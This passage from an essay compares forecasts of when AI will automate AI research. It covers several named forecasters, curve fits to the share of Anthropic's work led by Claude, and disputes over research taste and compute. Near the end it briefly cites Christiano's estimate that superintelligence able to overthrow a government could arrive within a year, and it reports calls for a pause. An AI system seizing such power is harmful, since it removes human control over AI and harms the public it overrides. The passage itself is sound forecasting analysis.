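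Cotra concludes that a naive extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. It is naive because nobody has measured how much each step raises the pace, and because it ignores the time it takes to train a model. Cotra also worked only from the public version of METR's assessment. The calculation shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is.

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is that AI systems have solved famous mathematical problems through persistence and by connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. However, they show little sign of being able to ask profound new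 questions.

Patel argues that AI research needs such questions even less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while an AI company mostly wants to know whether a new training recipe works. This is a good reason to expect AI to find many improvements, but a less convincing reason to think it can replace the best researchers, because small training experiments give less definite results than a proof checker.

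Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil doubts that AI systems with a fixed stock of chips and data could improve themselves by many orders of magnitude before progress stalls. Both agree that a 20% chance is high enough to require a serious plan.

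| Who | Forecast |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher by March 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | A superhuman AI researcher, probably in 2027 |
| Cotra | Superintelligence within a year, on a naive extrapolation |
| Patel | AI equal to the best AI researchers within about two years, and to the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Erdil | About 20% for an intelligence explosion before 2029; full automation around 2040 |

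The entries describe different events, so the forecasters disagree less than their dates suggest. A change in definition can move a forecast by decades. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

### Three curves through the same data

Extrapolations also disagree because many curves can fit a short trend. Todd extended Anthropic's figures on automation and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The figures cover only six months, in which the share of work led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Mowshowitz quotes this projection as support for METR's result.

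These projections assume that the February share was exactly 1%. If the share itself grew exponentially, it would pass 100% in November 2026, which is impossible. It makes more sense to apply exponential growth to the ratio of Claude-led work to other work, which rose from 0.01 to 0.35 and has no upper limit. An S-curve also starts almost exponentially but levels off, and the share might do so at 40% if the rest of the work needed judgement that AI lacked. The table compares exponential growth in the ratio, the S-curve and a straight line.

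| Curve | November 2026 | February 2027 | January 2028 | Labour uplift in January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential growth of the ratio | 67% | 92% | Over 99.9% | Thousands |
| Straight line | 39% | 51% | 97% | About 30 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 40% | 38% | 40% | 40% | 1.7 |

All three curves match both data points exactly. The last column uses Amdahl's law and assumes that Claude-led work takes no human time and that nothing else gets faster. The first assumption is too generous, because people still supervise that work, and supervision would soon become the bottleneck on the two upper curves.

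The straight line and the S-curve differ by only one percentage point in November 2026 but by 11 points in February 2027, so a few more months of data would be more useful than a better formula. Todd's dates are close to the straight line. Even if they prove right and Claude leads nearly all the work, people would still supervise it, so the work would not be fully automated.

### What the dates depend on

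Whether the curve levels off depends largely on whether AI acquires research taste as quickly as it learned to code. *State of play of AI progress*, which Nathan Lambert wrote for Interconnects in 2025 as a reply to *AI 2027*, makes the clearest argument that it won't. Lambert describes machine learning research as messy work in which people poke around in data, build intuitions and sometimes start a large training run on a hunch. AI systems are good at improving a narrow score, but that differs from coming up with the kind of idea that led someone to train GPT-3.

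Greenblatt replied that *AI 2027* already allows for this. In the scenario, automating all research engineering makes AI R&D only about five times as fast (Greenblatt would guess three). People would then need about five years to build AI that can do the messy part if they had no help from AI, but they need much less time because they do have that help. The disagreement is therefore about whether five years is long enough, and there is no known figure to check that estimate against.

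The evidence since then is mixed. Models have quickly become more efficient at choosing experiments, but they barely beat guessing at choosing between research proposals. Lambert was probably too pessimistic about how far AI could get by improving scores, but may still be right about the remaining choices.

Lambert also expected progress to slow as computing power became more expensive, and doubted that companies would give AI researchers billions of dollars' worth of it. Erdil doubts that a software-only explosion will happen, partly because compute is limited. But companies keep buying chips, so progress may still be fast for several years even if a shortage limits an explosion. Lambert predicted that AI would make "a ton of progress" without an obvious acceleration. METR's result is evidence against this, although the speed-up is hard to see in public scores.

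Commentators also disagree about whether gains on well-specified tasks carry over to other work. Lambert argues that companies treat popular benchmarks as training goals, so rising scores partly reflect where they have directed their effort. Patel accepts a version of this argument in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), saying that current models lack basic learning abilities and that a system like GPT-6 could not automate all white-collar work. Patel expects automated AI research to supply the missing abilities, while Erdil expects full automation to take much longer.

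Erdil expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If AI research speeds up dramatically in 2027 but these abilities do not arrive, that would suggest that the gains from faster research carry over poorly to abilities like these.

Finally, companies or governments could decide to slow down. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks that if nobody slows down, there is a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano wants companies to pause work on better frontier algorithms until security and alignment catch up. Lifland and colleagues also want a pause, while Erdil thinks it is too early for one.

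Their forecast for 2027 likewise assumes that nobody deliberately slows progress by much, though they published it partly to prompt such a slowdown. If companies do pause and no superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the forecast will be impossible to grade fairly unless people record now what would count as a substantial slowdown.
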